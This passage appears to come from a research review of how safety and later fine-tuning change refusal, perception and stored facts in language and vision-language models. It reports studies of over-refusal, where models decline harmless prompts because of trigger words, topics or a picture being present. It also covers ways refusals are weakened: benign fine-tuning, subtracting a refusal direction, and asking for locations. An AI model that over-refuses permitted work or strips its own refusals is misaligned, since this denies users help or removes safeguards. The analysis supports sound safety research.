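Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from activations at the last token of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *DataShield* that the harmfulness and compliance directions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct were nearly perpendicular in the middle layers.

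Since directions with a low cosine can still affect each other, Zhao and colleagues also tested what each one does. They told the model what a user wanted, such as to make a cake, and had it answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. "Certainly" typically opens a compliant reply, but here it meant that the request was harmful. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer about the cake from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

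The switch to "Certainly" is stronger evidence, because a general push towards refusal would not produce that word. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because it is both the correct answer about a cake and a natural way to begin a refusal. "No" is also ambiguous in the bomb version, where reversing the harmfulness direction and adding the refusal direction both changed "Certainly" to "No", apparently because the first altered the model's judgment and the second favoured a refusing word.

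### Refusal lost under later fine-tuning

After developers train a chat model for a new task, it often refuses fewer harmful requests, even if the new training data contain nothing harmful. The model may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but refuse less often. Several studies from 2026 tested which of these happens.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 10,000 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and general reasoning. After fine-tuning, the smaller model fulfilled 20.3 percent of 300 harmful prompts, up from 10.0 percent, and the larger model fulfilled 25.3 percent, up from 13.3 percent. The researchers trained two linear probes at every layer, before and after fine-tuning.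 One predicted whether a request was harmful, and its accuracy stayed at about 0.98 in both models. The other predicted whether the model would refuse, and after fine-tuning its accuracy fell to that of always guessing the more common outcome.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognise harmful requests but no longer act on that recognition. The second claim is too strong, because both models still declined to fulfil roughly three-quarters or more of the harmful prompts. The probe's failure shows only that a linear classifier could no longer predict from the activations which requests the model would refuse.

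They also measured movement along a safety direction. To compute it, they paired each of 520 harmful prompts with both a refusal and a compliant reply, so the difference between the two averages could not come from the requests. They then projected the change due to fine-tuning onto this direction:

d = (h_after − h_before) · ŝ,

where ŝ is the safety direction scaled to length 1. A negative d means that the activation moved away from refusal. In the 7-billion-parameter model, d was negative in every layer they had singled out as important for safety, with a mean of −7.08. In the smaller model, some layers moved towards refusal and others away from it, and the mean was close to zero.

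The effect is also far from universal. The combination of weaker safety and intact reasoning did not appear in Qwen2.5 14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B, or in the smallest Qwen model when the researchers trained it on a different set of mathematics problems.

Cao and colleagues studied 138 fine-tuned models in a paper published in November 2026. Frozen probes at the last token of the request detected harm as well as they had before fine-tuning, even in a model that complied with 91.7 percent of the harmful requests. But at the last template token, the separation between harmful and harmless requests shrank more in models that had become more compliant (rank correlation of −0.87).

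They scaled the probe's score so that harmless requests averaged 0 and harmful ones 1. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one request, for instructions on robbing a bank, scored 1.02 at the last template token, and the model refused it. After training on 1,600 general instructions, the score fell to 0.52 and the model began to plan the robbery. After the same amount of training on school mathematics, the score was 1.01 and the model still refused.

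Models refuse more often when the score is higher, but the score does not predict every refusal. Where fine-tuning had weakened refusal, the median score at this token was 0.39 for harmful requests that models complied with and 0.62 for those they still refused. In the same models, separation at the end of the request fell to a median of 84 percent of its original level on requests from collections not used to train the probes, so fine-tuning may have weakened harm recognition somewhat. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position.

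In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a model regains refusal after losing it. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra refusal training, with either 256 or about 10,000 examples, until neither model gave any harmful answers on their benchmark. Full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions then raised the rate of harmful answers to between 60 and 86 percent, depending on the model and the data. Ten safety examples brought the rate back to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary instructions, 50 safety examples were enough.

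Some refusals returned without retraining. When Guo and colleagues made one Llama version begin its replies with an apology, its rate of harmful answers fell from 59.6 to 2.1 percent. In the version with less refusal training, the rate fell from 85.7 to 34.9 percent. A fixed opening adds no knowledge of what is harmful, so the models must have kept at least part of what they needed to refuse.

Guo and colleagues also patched in the final-layer vector from before the ordinary fine-tuning, which restored 96.9 percent of the original margin between refusing and compliant words. Because the final layer is so close to the output, this result gives little evidence about where the fault arose.

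All these studies concern the loss of safety. They show that harm recognition and refusal can change separately, but not that safety training leaves a model's usefulness intact. Guo and colleagues' refusal training, with 10,000 examples, lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 68.6 to 63.1 percent, and its score on an easy science test from 82.2 to 72.5 percent. Qwen lost only half a point on MMLU and about three points on the science test. Later training on the 100 ordinary instructions weakened refusal and also lowered the MMLU scores of the two Llama versions by another 14 to 16 points.

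### False refusals triggered by wording or topic

Refusal training pairs a whole request with a refusal, without marking which part of the request was harmful. For example, a user might ask for help making a testimonial video with actors who pose as real customers. Only the deception is objectionable, but training on this example also links refusal to making videos and to asking for help.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested this on a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely refused. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to keep only their harmless content. For instance, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. The model refused 3.6 percent of the rewritten requests before safety fine-tuning and all of them after training on harmful requests alone. When the training data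 also included ordinary instructions with helpful answers, it still refused 71 percent. It refused looser paraphrases of the rewritten requests less often, down to 45 percent for the most distant ones.

The refusals also spread to unrelated tasks. In one experiment that included ordinary instructions in the training data, the Llama model went from refusing none of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K to refusing 95.75 percent. Its accuracy could therefore not exceed 4.25 percent, even if every answer it gave was correct. A Qwen2.5 model with the same training refused 30.4 percent. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by keywords. They started from models that refused almost nothing, so commercial models may react less strongly. The experiment shows how a benchmark score can fall sharply without any loss of mathematical ability.

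*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains why refusal spreads from toxic prompts to those that only look toxic. A training step that makes a model more likely to refuse one prompt also affects other prompts, and the effect is larger if training influences both in similar ways. The researchers measured this coupling during safety fine-tuning, using 25 toxic prompts, 25 that only looked toxic and 25 ordinary ones. It stayed particularly high between the toxic prompts and those that only looked toxic, so training the model to refuse the first group also taught it to refuse the second.

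A single word can trigger a refusal. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, studied eight instruction-tuned models with up to 27 billion parameters. In one experiment, they added an unrelated word to the end of each of 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. The ten words with the strongest effect in a vocabulary scan raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points compared with neutral words. The scan ranked sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime highest. Replacing one sensitive-sounding word with a milder synonym reduced false refusals in all eight models.

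Zhang and colleagues added 24 harm words and 24 neutral counterparts to 96 prompts and compared the activations to see how such different words produce the same result. At the position of the added word, most of the difference was specific to that word. Just before the reply, 21 of the 24 harm words had shifted the activations in much the same direction. Adding that direction to the activations increased refusals in every model, so the words seem to act through a common refusal signal that forms after the model has read them.

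This happens partly because the model misinterprets the prompt. In almost all its refusals of the harmless prompts, Qwen3.5-4B treated the stray word as part of what the user wanted. Yet in a separate test with harmful prompts, it could often identify the word that did not belong, and still refused more often.

A whole topic may work in the same way. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) examined Gemma 2 2B-IT, a small Google model, with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features. The model refused 16 of 100 harmless biology prompts and answered the other 84, and a refusal-related feature was active during 82 of those answers. Such features were equally present when the model answered hazardous prompts, so DeLeeuw suggests that they may detect biology rather than danger.

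That interpretation is tentative. DeLeeuw built the audit over a hackathon weekend and chose the features statistically, without confirming what they represent. Many respond to general technical or governance vocabulary. The comparison also covered only biology, so testing whether the features respond to biology in particular would require prompts on other subjects. Either way, a refusal-related feature can be active without causing a refusal.

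Other small models did refuse most of the harmless biology prompts. On a separate set of 23 harmless prompts, Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 83 percent and Phi-3-mini 87 percent, and both refused 95 percent of the hazardous ones. Llama 3.2 1B distinguished the two kinds better, refusing 30 percent of the harmless prompts and 91 percent of the hazardous ones.

It is harder to tell whether false refusals start with a misreading of the request or with an overcautious output policy. Zhao and colleagues found that at the end of the request, the model's representations of harmless requests it refused were still closer to those of harmless requests than harmful ones, which points to the output policy. Cao and colleagues' results point the same way. Their probes flagged 47 to 83 percent of harmless but harmful-looking prompts as harmful at the last template token, and only 1 to 6 percent at the end of the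 request. However, the probes at the end of the request also caught only 27 to 51 percent of harmful requests from new sources, so part of the difference comes from their lower sensitivity.

Weng and colleagues found that perception plays some part. Harmless prompts that models refused had higher harm-recognition scores than similar ones they answered, but lower scores than openly harmful requests. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' result, because a request can be closer to the harmless group than to the harmful one and still look more harmful than most harmless requests. If a model needs little evidence of harm to refuse, a slightly raised estimate of harm could then be enough.

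## What happens to visual perception

It is hard to tell from text alone whether a model misread a request or read it correctly and refused anyway. Images make this easier because researchers can keep the image and the question fixed and change only the instruction, or freeze the image encoder and train only the language model behind it.

### A cautious prompt on unchanged weights

Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, tested whether vision-language models that decline a question about a picture can still identify the answer from it. They ran Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-v1.6 (7 billion parameters), and Phi-3-Vision on 2,000 questions with pictures from each of three benchmarks. VQA-v2 contains open questions about varied photographs, GQA contains questions about objects and how they relate, and POPE contains yes-or-no questions about whether a certain object is in the picture.

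The models answered every question under two instructions. The default instruction was to answer concisely based on the picture. The cautious one was to answer only when the evidence was clearly visible, and otherwise to reply that they could not determine the answer. Gupta and Chakraborty call the second condition "safety-constrained", but it tests abstention under uncertainty on ordinary benchmark questions. The weights stayed the same throughout, so the experiment cannot show what safety fine-tuning does to perception.

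Qwen3-VL never abstained under the default instruction. Under the cautious instruction, it abstained on 32 percent of VQA-v2 questions, 28 percent of GQA questions and 56 percent of POPE questions. Phi-3-Vision's abstention rate rose from 4–7 percent under the default instruction to 36–44 percent under the cautious one. With the cautious instruction, LLaVA abstained on 13 percent of VQA-v2 questions but only 3 or 4 percent of questions in the other two datasets.

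Some of these abstentions look needless. Asked where a bus was, Qwen3-VL answered "On the street" by default and "Not visible" under the cautious prompt. In other cases, the model seems to have done what the prompt asked. When asked where some animals live, its answer changed from "In the zoo" to "Not visible", and a photograph seldom shows where an animal lives. Some may not be abstentions, because the researchers detected them by keywords that included "not visible". Asked whether a picture contained a car, Qwen3-VL answered "No" by default and "Not visible" under the cautious prompt, which amounts to the same answer.

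To find out whether the models still used the picture when they abstained, Gupta and Chakraborty blurred each picture heavily and measured how the model's score for one token changed. At each layer they computed

V = z(sharp) − z(blurred),

where z is the score for that token before the model converts scores into probabilities. A large V means that the token's score depends on detail in the picture. V did not collapse when the models abstained, and the researchers conclude that perception survives the cautious prompt largely intact. Captions in their appendix qualify this, since they describe the picture's influence on abstentions as weakening in the deeper layers of Qwen3-VL and LLaVA.

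The larger problem is that they tracked the first token the model generated from the sharp picture. When the model abstains, that token is part of the abstention, like the "Not" in "Not visible", so V measures how much the picture contributed to the decision to abstain. If someone asks for the time and the clock in the picture is too small to read, the sharp picture may well support "Not" more strongly than a blur does, even though the model can't read the time from either. A high V shows that the model was using the picture, but it doesn't show that the activations contained the answer. Tracking the first token of the model's default answer would have been a closer test.

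Gupta and Chakraborty also argue that uncertainty alone does not explain the abstentions, because two measures of the model's confidence in its next token were similar whether it answered or abstained. But a model can be confident that its next word is "Not" and still be unsure what the picture shows.

### How many recovered answers are right

An intervention on the activations gives better evidence. At each layer, Gupta and Chakraborty computed a refusal direction from the model's abstentions and answers under the cautious prompt, then subtracted the whole vector as the model ran. This shifts the average activation for abstentions to the average for answers. Subtracting the vector made all three models abstain less, and adding it made them abstain more. Subtracting it at a single layer had more effect in late layers than in early ones.

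The researchers say that suppressing refusal "restores grounded answers". By their definition, though, an answer is grounded if something observable in the picture supports it, even if it is wrong. Their own results make a stricter test possible. If ΔC is the rise in the share of correct answers and ΔW the rise in the share of wrong ones, the share of net new answers that are right is

ΔC / (ΔC + ΔW).

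For Qwen3-VL on VQA-v2, correct answers rose by 0.18 and wrong answers by 0.05, so about 78 percent of the net new answers were correct. The table gives the same calculation for the other benchmarks and for Phi-3-Vision. LLaVA abstained too rarely on most questions for the result to be very informative.

| Model and benchmark | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net new answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
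| Qwen3-VL, VQA-v2 | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.05 → 0.10 | 0.32 → 0.09 | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL, GQA | 0.53 → 0.63 | 0.19 → 0.32 | 0.28 → 0.05 | 43% |
| Qwen3-VL, POPE | 0.41 → 0.68 | 0.03 → 0.33 | 0.56 → 0.01 | 47% |
| Phi-3-Vision, VQA-v2 | 0.34 → 0.39 | 0.22 → 0.28 | 0.44 → 0.33 | 45% |
| Phi-3-Vision, GQA | 0.33 → 0.45 | 0.27 → 0.25 | 0.40 → 0.30 | wrong answers fell |
| Phi-3-Vision, POPE | 0.55 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.05 | 0.36 → 0.10 | wrong answers fell |

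The percentages assume that the intervention did not change the answers to questions the model was already answering. For Phi-3-Vision that assumption is false on two benchmarks. On GQA its correct answers rose by 12 points while its abstentions fell by only 10, so some answers must have gone from wrong to right. The same could have happened unseen in the other rows, in either direction. (The published shares for Qwen3-VL on POPE after the intervention also add up to 1.02, so its 47 percent is approximate.)

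The VQA-v2 result for Qwen3-VL supports Gupta and Chakraborty's conclusion. Most VQA-v2 questions are too open-ended to answer by guessing, so a model that answers nearly four-fifths of the recovered ones correctly must have had the visual information it needed. The GQA evidence is mixed. Many GQA questions also have a wide range of possible answers, so 43 percent accuracy is probably well above guessing, but the model was wrong more often than right.

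On POPE, the recovered answers were no more accurate than random guessing. The intervention may be partly responsible. Where "Not visible" means "No", pushing the activations away from it could push the model towards a false "Yes".

These figures also suggest that the model abstained on harder questions. When Qwen3-VL still answered under the cautious prompt, it was right 93 percent of the time on VQA-v2, 74 percent on GQA and 93 percent on POPE. Its accuracy on the recovered answers was much lower on all three. On GQA, suppressing refusal added more wrong answers than right ones, so the cautious prompt would be better for a user who minds a wrong answer more than a missing one. A fuller test would compare the recovered answers with the model's default answers to the same questions.

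### Fine-tuning with a frozen encoder

Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, changed the weights of vision-language models. They studied requests that a model answers with a point or a box on the picture, which a robot or a computer-use agent might then act on. Models often refuse a harmful request in words but comply when the same request asks for a location. One model refused to say in text which part of a room would let someone inject drugs without staff noticing, but drew a box around the spot when asked for one. Averaged over five models, the refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower for locations than for text, depending on the type of harm.

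To close this gap, the researchers made two fine-tuned versions each of Qwen3-VL-8B and VisionReasoner-7B. The training data contained 120 to 300 refusals, 1,400 to 2,200 harmless requests with the model's own correct answers, and 1,548 ordinary localisation tasks. They froze the image encoder and the module connecting it to the language model, so training could change only how the language model used each picture.

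The models refused harmful requests for a location more often, by 76 to 90 percentage points averaged over three types of harm. False refusals rose by 2.3 to 3.5 points, averaged over five tests. Four of the tests used harmless requests from the same two areas as the training data, and the models never refused more than 5.3 percent of these. The fifth, MOSSBench, is a separate collection of harmless requests with pictures that tend to provoke refusals. False refusals on it rose by 7 to 12 points, in one version of Qwen3-VL from 15.3 to 24.7 percent.

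The models could still find things in a picture after safety fine-tuning. On PointArena, which counts a point as correct if it falls inside the target, that version of Qwen3-VL scored 65.5 percent before training and 65.4 percent after. Both versions of VisionReasoner improved by 1 to 2 points. These results show that safety fine-tuning can leave this ability intact when the training data also includes localisation tasks, as it did here.

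Two further experiments separate perception from output policy more clearly. In one, the researchers removed all the safety examples that took the form of ordinary questions, including harmless ones. The resulting model falsely refused 55.0 percent of the harmless requests in MOSSBench, but its score on PointArena, which tests how well a model locates objects, was 68.2 percent, higher than the original model's.

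In the other experiment, they removed every training example with real coordinates, and the PointArena score fell to 6.7 percent. When they trained on the same mixture but wrote the refusals in the model's coordinate format, with a dummy box in the corner of the picture, the score was 52.5 percent. A dummy box contains no information about where anything is, so it cannot have taught the model to find objects. The model that scored 6.7 percent must therefore have kept most of the skill but largely stopped giving coordinates. The experiment does not explain the remaining 13 points.

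Shayegani and colleagues also projected activations at the end of the prompt onto a refusal direction, scaled so that harmless text requests averaged 0 and harmful ones averaged 1. Fine-tuning moved harmful requests, most of all those for a location, towards the harmful end, while harmless requests stayed near the harmless end. This fits the low rate of false refusals on the same harmless requests. The result is weaker evidence about perception, because a model could get worse at recognising colours or positions without its activations moving along that direction.

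### Accuracy losses after VLGuard training

Most evidence that safety training on images causes damage involves VLGuard, a dataset of about 2,000 unsafe examples, mostly answered with short refusals, and about 1,000 harmless ones. Shayegani and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on VLGuard raised another Qwen3-VL model's false refusal rate on MOSSBench from 21.0 to 95.0 percent. Models trained on VLGuard also score lower on general image benchmarks, which could reflect worse perception or more refusals.

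In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) turned Llama-2-Chat 7B into a vision-language model by training it on pictures paired with questions and answers (visual instruction tuning). This weakened its refusals, even though they had filtered unsafe material out of the data. After they trained it on the safety dataset VLGuard, harmful replies to requests with pictures fell from 96.2 to 0.7 percent, but the model's average score on three benchmarks of visual ability also fell, from 64.3 to 42.3 percent.

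MME accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total loss across the three benchmarks. It has two answer options, and the score fell from 61.2 to 2.01 percent. Losses were small on the two benchmarks with four options, from 65.3 to 60.1 percent on MMBench and from 67.1 to 64.3 percent on SEEDBench. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model may have lost what it had learned from visual instruction tuning, but the uneven losses suggest another explanation.

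A model that couldn't perceive the images could still get about half the questions right on a two-option test by guessing, so poor perception cannot explain a score of 2 percent. The researchers marked an answer correct only if it exactly matched the correct option, so the model must nearly always have replied with something else. Refusals are the most likely explanation, because the same training raised the refusal rate on harmless text questions in XSTest, a benchmark for false refusals, from 19.6 to 73.2 percent. However, exact-match scoring marks refusals, long explanations and wrong options all as incorrect, so the scores can't confirm this.

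Preference training on pictures produced a milder version of the same pattern. Lee and colleagues used DPO to train a similar model on SPA-VL, a dataset of safety preferences about pictures. The model's scores on MMBench and SEEDBench changed by a point or less. Its MME score fell from 63.2 to 50.2 percent, and its false refusals on XSTest rose from 14.4 to 42.0.

The order of training mattered a great deal. When the researchers mixed VLGuard into visual instruction tuning instead of adding it afterwards, the average benchmark score was 64.1 percent, almost the same as without safety training. Harmful replies to picture requests still fell to 3.1 percent, although the model remained much less safe on text. The researchers also averaged the weights of the VLGuard model and a model trained on more picture conversations, in a ratio of 4 to 6. The merged model scored 61.6 percent and was about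 as safe as the VLGuard model. Merging is a useful remedy, but it does not show that the VLGuard model had kept its visual skill, because the other model had visual skill of its own.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, came closer to separating refusals from wrong answers. They trained three vision-language models on VLGuard, and the losses varied widely. Qwen2-VL-7B fell by 7 points on MMStar, 9 on MMMU and 17 on MMT-Bench, which test general visual abilities with one or more pictures per question. InternVL2.5-8B lost only 1 to 2 points on each. The researchers read the failed responses and found that most began with "I'm sorry". They give no exact counts, so the exact split between refusals and wrong answers is unknown.

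A follow-up test used harmless instructions from another benchmark. The VLGuard version of Qwen2-VL refused 32.6 percent of them with the matching picture, 42.2 percent with a plain white picture and 17.6 percent with no picture. InternVL2.5 showed the same order, with 42.5, 48.7 and 38.0 percent. A white picture contains nothing the model could mistake for something dangerous, so at least some of these refusals must come from a learned tendency to refuse when a picture is present. The rates without a picture show that the text alone also triggered many refusals.

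Ding and colleagues then kept VLGuard's pictures and questions but replaced the refusals to unsafe requests with short explanations of the danger followed by a safe response. Qwen2-VL recovered 16 of the 17 points it had lost on MMT-Bench and 6 of the 7 on MMStar. Most of that damage therefore came from the form of the replies rather than from training on unsafe pictures. On MMMU, whose questions also require specialist knowledge, the model recovered only about 3 of its 9 points. Something other than blunt refusals may have caused the remaining loss on MMMU.

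The new replies also made the model less cautious. Training on VLGuard's original refusals had raised its accuracy on unsafe situations to 62.1 percent, compared with 23.0 percent with explanations, but had also made it refuse many safe ones. Another dataset from the same researchers pairs two pictures in each example and explains how they combine to create a danger. It raised InternVL2.5's average on five general benchmarks from 60.5 to 61.3 percent but lowered the model's accuracy on safe situations from 99.7 to 87.7 percent. General benchmark scores can improve while a model becomes more cautious about harmless requests, because few benchmark questions look dangerous.

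### Safety training inside the encoder

The results change when researchers train the encoder itself. Many vision-language models process images with CLIP, a pair of encoders that turns pictures and captions into vectors in a shared space. The vector for a picture of a dog should be close to the vector for the caption "a photo of a dog". In zero-shot classification, which requires no further training, researchers compare a picture's vector with those of several captions and choose the closest. CLIP cannot refuse to answer, so if its accuracy falls, its vectors must have changed.

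*Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned both of CLIP's encoders to make them less sensitive to sexual, violent and other unsafe content. The training data matched each unsafe picture and caption with a safe pair, and the training moved the unsafe vectors towards the safe ones. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) repeated this training and found that average zero-shot accuracy on 11 datasets fell from 74.3 to 52.2 percent.

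Fine-tuning on the safe pairs alone, without redirecting any unsafe content, reduced the average to 67.3 percent. If the two effects add up, about 7 of the 22 lost points came from adapting CLIP to one set of photographs and 15 from redirecting unsafe content. A test using only pictures from the same source as the training data would have shown an improvement, because on those pictures Safe-CLIP found the right one for a harmless caption 49.1 percent of the time, compared with 36.8 percent for the original CLIP.

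Yousaf and colleagues trace much of the damage to the fixed target that Safe-CLIP assigns to each unsafe item. In their example, the unsafe caption describes a gun on a table next to a child, and its assigned safe caption describes a cake on a table next to fruit. For each unsafe picture, one part of the training minimises

L = −log [ exp(cos(v, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(v, tⱼ)/τ) ],

where v is the picture's new vector, tᵢ is the original vector of its assigned safe caption, the sum covers all the safe captions in the same training batch, and τ is a constant. The top of the fraction pulls the gun picture towards the cake. The bottom pushes it away from every other safe caption in the batch, even one about a child sitting at a table with some food, which describes the scene far better.

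The encoder uses the same weights to compute vectors for pictures of guns and for harmless pictures of children and tables, so moving a gun picture's vector a long way towards an unrelated target can also shift the vectors of harmless pictures. Repeated over many thousands of mismatched pairs, this blurs distinctions unrelated to safety that CLIP had learned in pretraining.

SafeR-CLIP instead picks the safe caption closest in meaning to each unsafe one. It also stops pushing against the other safe captions and pushes only against the original unsafe caption:

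L = log [ 1 + exp(cos(v, t_unsafe) − cos(v, t_closest)) ].

Training starts with the pairs that need the smallest moves. Average zero-shot accuracy was 60.2 percent, 8 points higher than Safe-CLIP's. An image generator produced about as little unsafe content with the new text encoder as with Safe-CLIP's. By the same rough subtraction as before, redirection now lowered accuracy by about 7 points instead of 15. Accuracy was still 14 points below the original CLIP's, so a better target reduces the distortion but does not remove it.

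Wrong labels are another source of distortion. To make the unsafe pairs in these datasets, a language model rewrites a harmless caption around a harmful concept, and an image generator draws the result. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, point out that a caption about fraud may yield a picture of an ordinary office. When they labelled captions and pictures separately in a new dataset of 195,000 examples, both were unsafe in only 52.3 percent of the generated pairs. Training that treats every generated item as unsafe would move harmless content in the other 47.7 percent. ShieldCLIP moves only the captions and pictures labelled unsafe and holds the rest close to their original positions. They report that this preserves the usefulness of the original space and reduces harmful outputs more than earlier methods do.

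A lower zero-shot score does not prove that the encoder has discarded the information. The captions work much like a frozen probe, and a classifier retrained on the new picture vectors might recover some of the lost accuracy. But a vision-language model that uses such an encoder without retraining has the same limitation as the frozen probe. When Yousaf and colleagues put their encoder into LLaVA this way, the share of its captions that were unsafe fell from 75.5 to 25.4 percent on one set of nude photographs. The language model was describing what the altered vectors conveyed and had learned no new refusals. If an encoder trained like this also blurs a harmless detail, suppressing refusal in the language model will not restore it.

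## What happens to factual knowledge

A language model has no separate store of facts that developers could freeze during safety fine-tuning, as they can freeze an image encoder to preserve perception. The weights that store a fact about Paris also help produce refusals, so safety fine-tuning could overwrite facts that do not appear in its training data. The most detailed comparison of stored facts before and after training examined general post-training, which teaches refusal along with other behaviors.

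### Where facts are stored before and after post-training

Du and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with their post-trained versions. They used activation patching to map the layers and token positions that affect whether a model judges a statement true or false. They tested seven sets of simple statements, including cities and their countries, comparisons of numbers, and Spanish words and their English translations. In both versions of Llama, the positions that mattered were the statement's subject, its object and the last token.

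The maps of base Llama and its fully post-trained version had correlations of 0.981 to 0.998, depending on the set. For another post-trained version, the correlation with the base was 0.997 on statements from that version's own fine-tuning data. Before comparing maps, the researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero and rounded the rest. This removes small differences, so the correlations show only that the peaks coincide.

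The base model's vectors nearly always work in the post-trained model, but the post-trained model's vectors often don't work in the base model. Post-training therefore seems to keep the old way of representing these facts usable and to add new ways that the base model cannot use.

The models' internal distinction between true and false also survived post-training. A probe trained on the base model's vectors classified statements as true or false in the post-trained Llama about as well as a probe trained on that model's own vectors. The two differed by less than 4 percentage points on all six test sets. The base model's refusal direction carried over much less well. Removing it from the post-trained model only cut refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 95 percent, while removing the post-trained model's own refusal direction cut them to 1 percent.

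This is good evidence that post-training leaves the general machinery of factual recall in place, but weaker evidence about individual facts, because each map averages over as many as 487 pairs of statements. If post-training had erased one fact in twenty, the peaks would probably have stayed where they were. The task was also easy, because the prompt contained four worked examples and the model only had to judge a statement, not produce the answer.

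### Facts that are stored but out of reach

To track individual facts, Zheng and colleagues trained a new model on statements about 100,000 fictitious people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They then taught it to answer questions about the same people, such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?", without teaching it any new facts. Finally, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people.

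Accuracy on the old people fell from nearly 100 to about 10 percent within the first 150 steps of that last stage. The stage lasted 62,500 steps, and the researchers thought it implausible that so much knowledge could vanish so early. In their recovery test, accuracy on held-out old people was still close to 100 percent after the collapse, and 96 percent at the end of the stage. The recovery test required an exact match, while accuracy during the collapse was measured on the first token only, so the scoring cannot have exaggerated the recovery.

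Almost all the forgetting was therefore spurious. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply its knowledge to a particular kind of question. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same space as the earlier question-and-answer training had, and the gradients for old and new people pointed in opposite directions. The researchers conclude that these steps undid the earlier training. Later steps changed the weights in a very different space, especially in the bottom layers, which process the input first. Changes in the activations also started in those layers and grew toward the output.

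This suggested freezing the bottom layers while the model learned about the new people. The table compares that with other remedies.

| Training on the new people | Accuracy on old people | Accuracy on new people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Subtracting part of the early weight change | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Freezing seven bottom layers and stopping early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
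| Mixing in 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Mixing in 50% of the old data | 80.6% | 99.9% |

Freezing requires almost no extra resources and no old data. However, it left less than half of the old facts retrievable, even though nearly all of them were still stored. Mixing in old data worked much better.

Freezing the bottom layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat reduced the effect of training it on the ten examples that remove its refusals. After training, its rate of harmful compliance was 99.8 percent with no layers frozen, 79.6 percent with three frozen, and 1.2 percent with six frozen. In a separate test that trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on corrected facts, freezing six layers lowered the success rate from 62.5 to 51.5 percent.

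Freezing layers could suit safety fine-tuning, since refusal training teaches few new facts. But in the Llama-2 test, freezing preserved the old behaviour by preventing the model from learning the new one. Freezing the same six layers during refusal training might produce a model that keeps its knowledge but does not learn to refuse.

### How a common shift hides facts

In October 2026, Palit and colleagues offered an explanation of how training can hide thousands of facts at once and sometimes bring them back. They trained a small transformer on two groups of fictitious people, A and B, and gave each group its own half of the possible answers. For example, everyone in A might come from Boston or Lima, and everyone in B from Oslo or Cairo. The researchers then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half.

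Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, although the training data never mentioned A again, and later declined slowly. Recall of B stayed mostly intact. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly from the start.

To explain this, the researchers built a simplified memory in which each fact links a key (the subject) to a value (the answer). The key of fact i is

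kᵢ = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · eᵢ,

where μ is a part that all keys share, eᵢ is a random part specific to that fact, and α sets how much they share. Questions about hometowns, for example, all have similar wording and differ only in the name. The specific parts of two keys are nearly perpendicular, so any two keys overlap by about α.

When training corrects the model's error on a new fact, it also moves the representations of all facts with overlapping keys. For an old fact a, the movement is approximately

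dhₐ/dt = −α · δ̄,

where hₐ is the fact's representation, t is training time and δ̄ is the average error gradient over the new facts. In words, each old representation moves against the average error on the new facts, at a speed proportional to how much the keys share. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is, so all of them move together. If the new answers are all Oslo or Cairo, the errors agree and every representation moves towards those cities. Boston then loses to Oslo, even though the model still ranks Boston above Lima for the right people. If the new answers come from both halves, the errors largely cancel and there is little common movement.

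The recovery depends on normalization, an operation in every transformer that rescales each vector to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a larger common shift leaves less room for the part of the vector that distinguishes one fact from another. If s is the size of the common shift, σ the size of the fact-specific part and d the number of dimensions, the shift changes at the rate

ds/dt = α√d · σ(σ·γ_common − s·γ_specific) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2).

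Here γ_common measures how far the common direction raises the right answer's score above the score of the model's current prediction, averaged over the new facts. γ_specific measures the same for the fact-specific parts. Only the bracketed expression can change sign, so it determines whether the shift grows or shrinks.

Early in training, the specific parts of the new facts point to wrong answers and γ_specific is negative. Shrinking these parts reduces the error, so the shift grows. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, γ_specific is positive and the common shift interferes with the right answers. Training then reduces the shift, and many old facts become readable again. Without normalization, the equation simplifies to ds/dt = α·γ_common, which has no term to reduce the shift, and in the simplified model the facts of A never became readable again.

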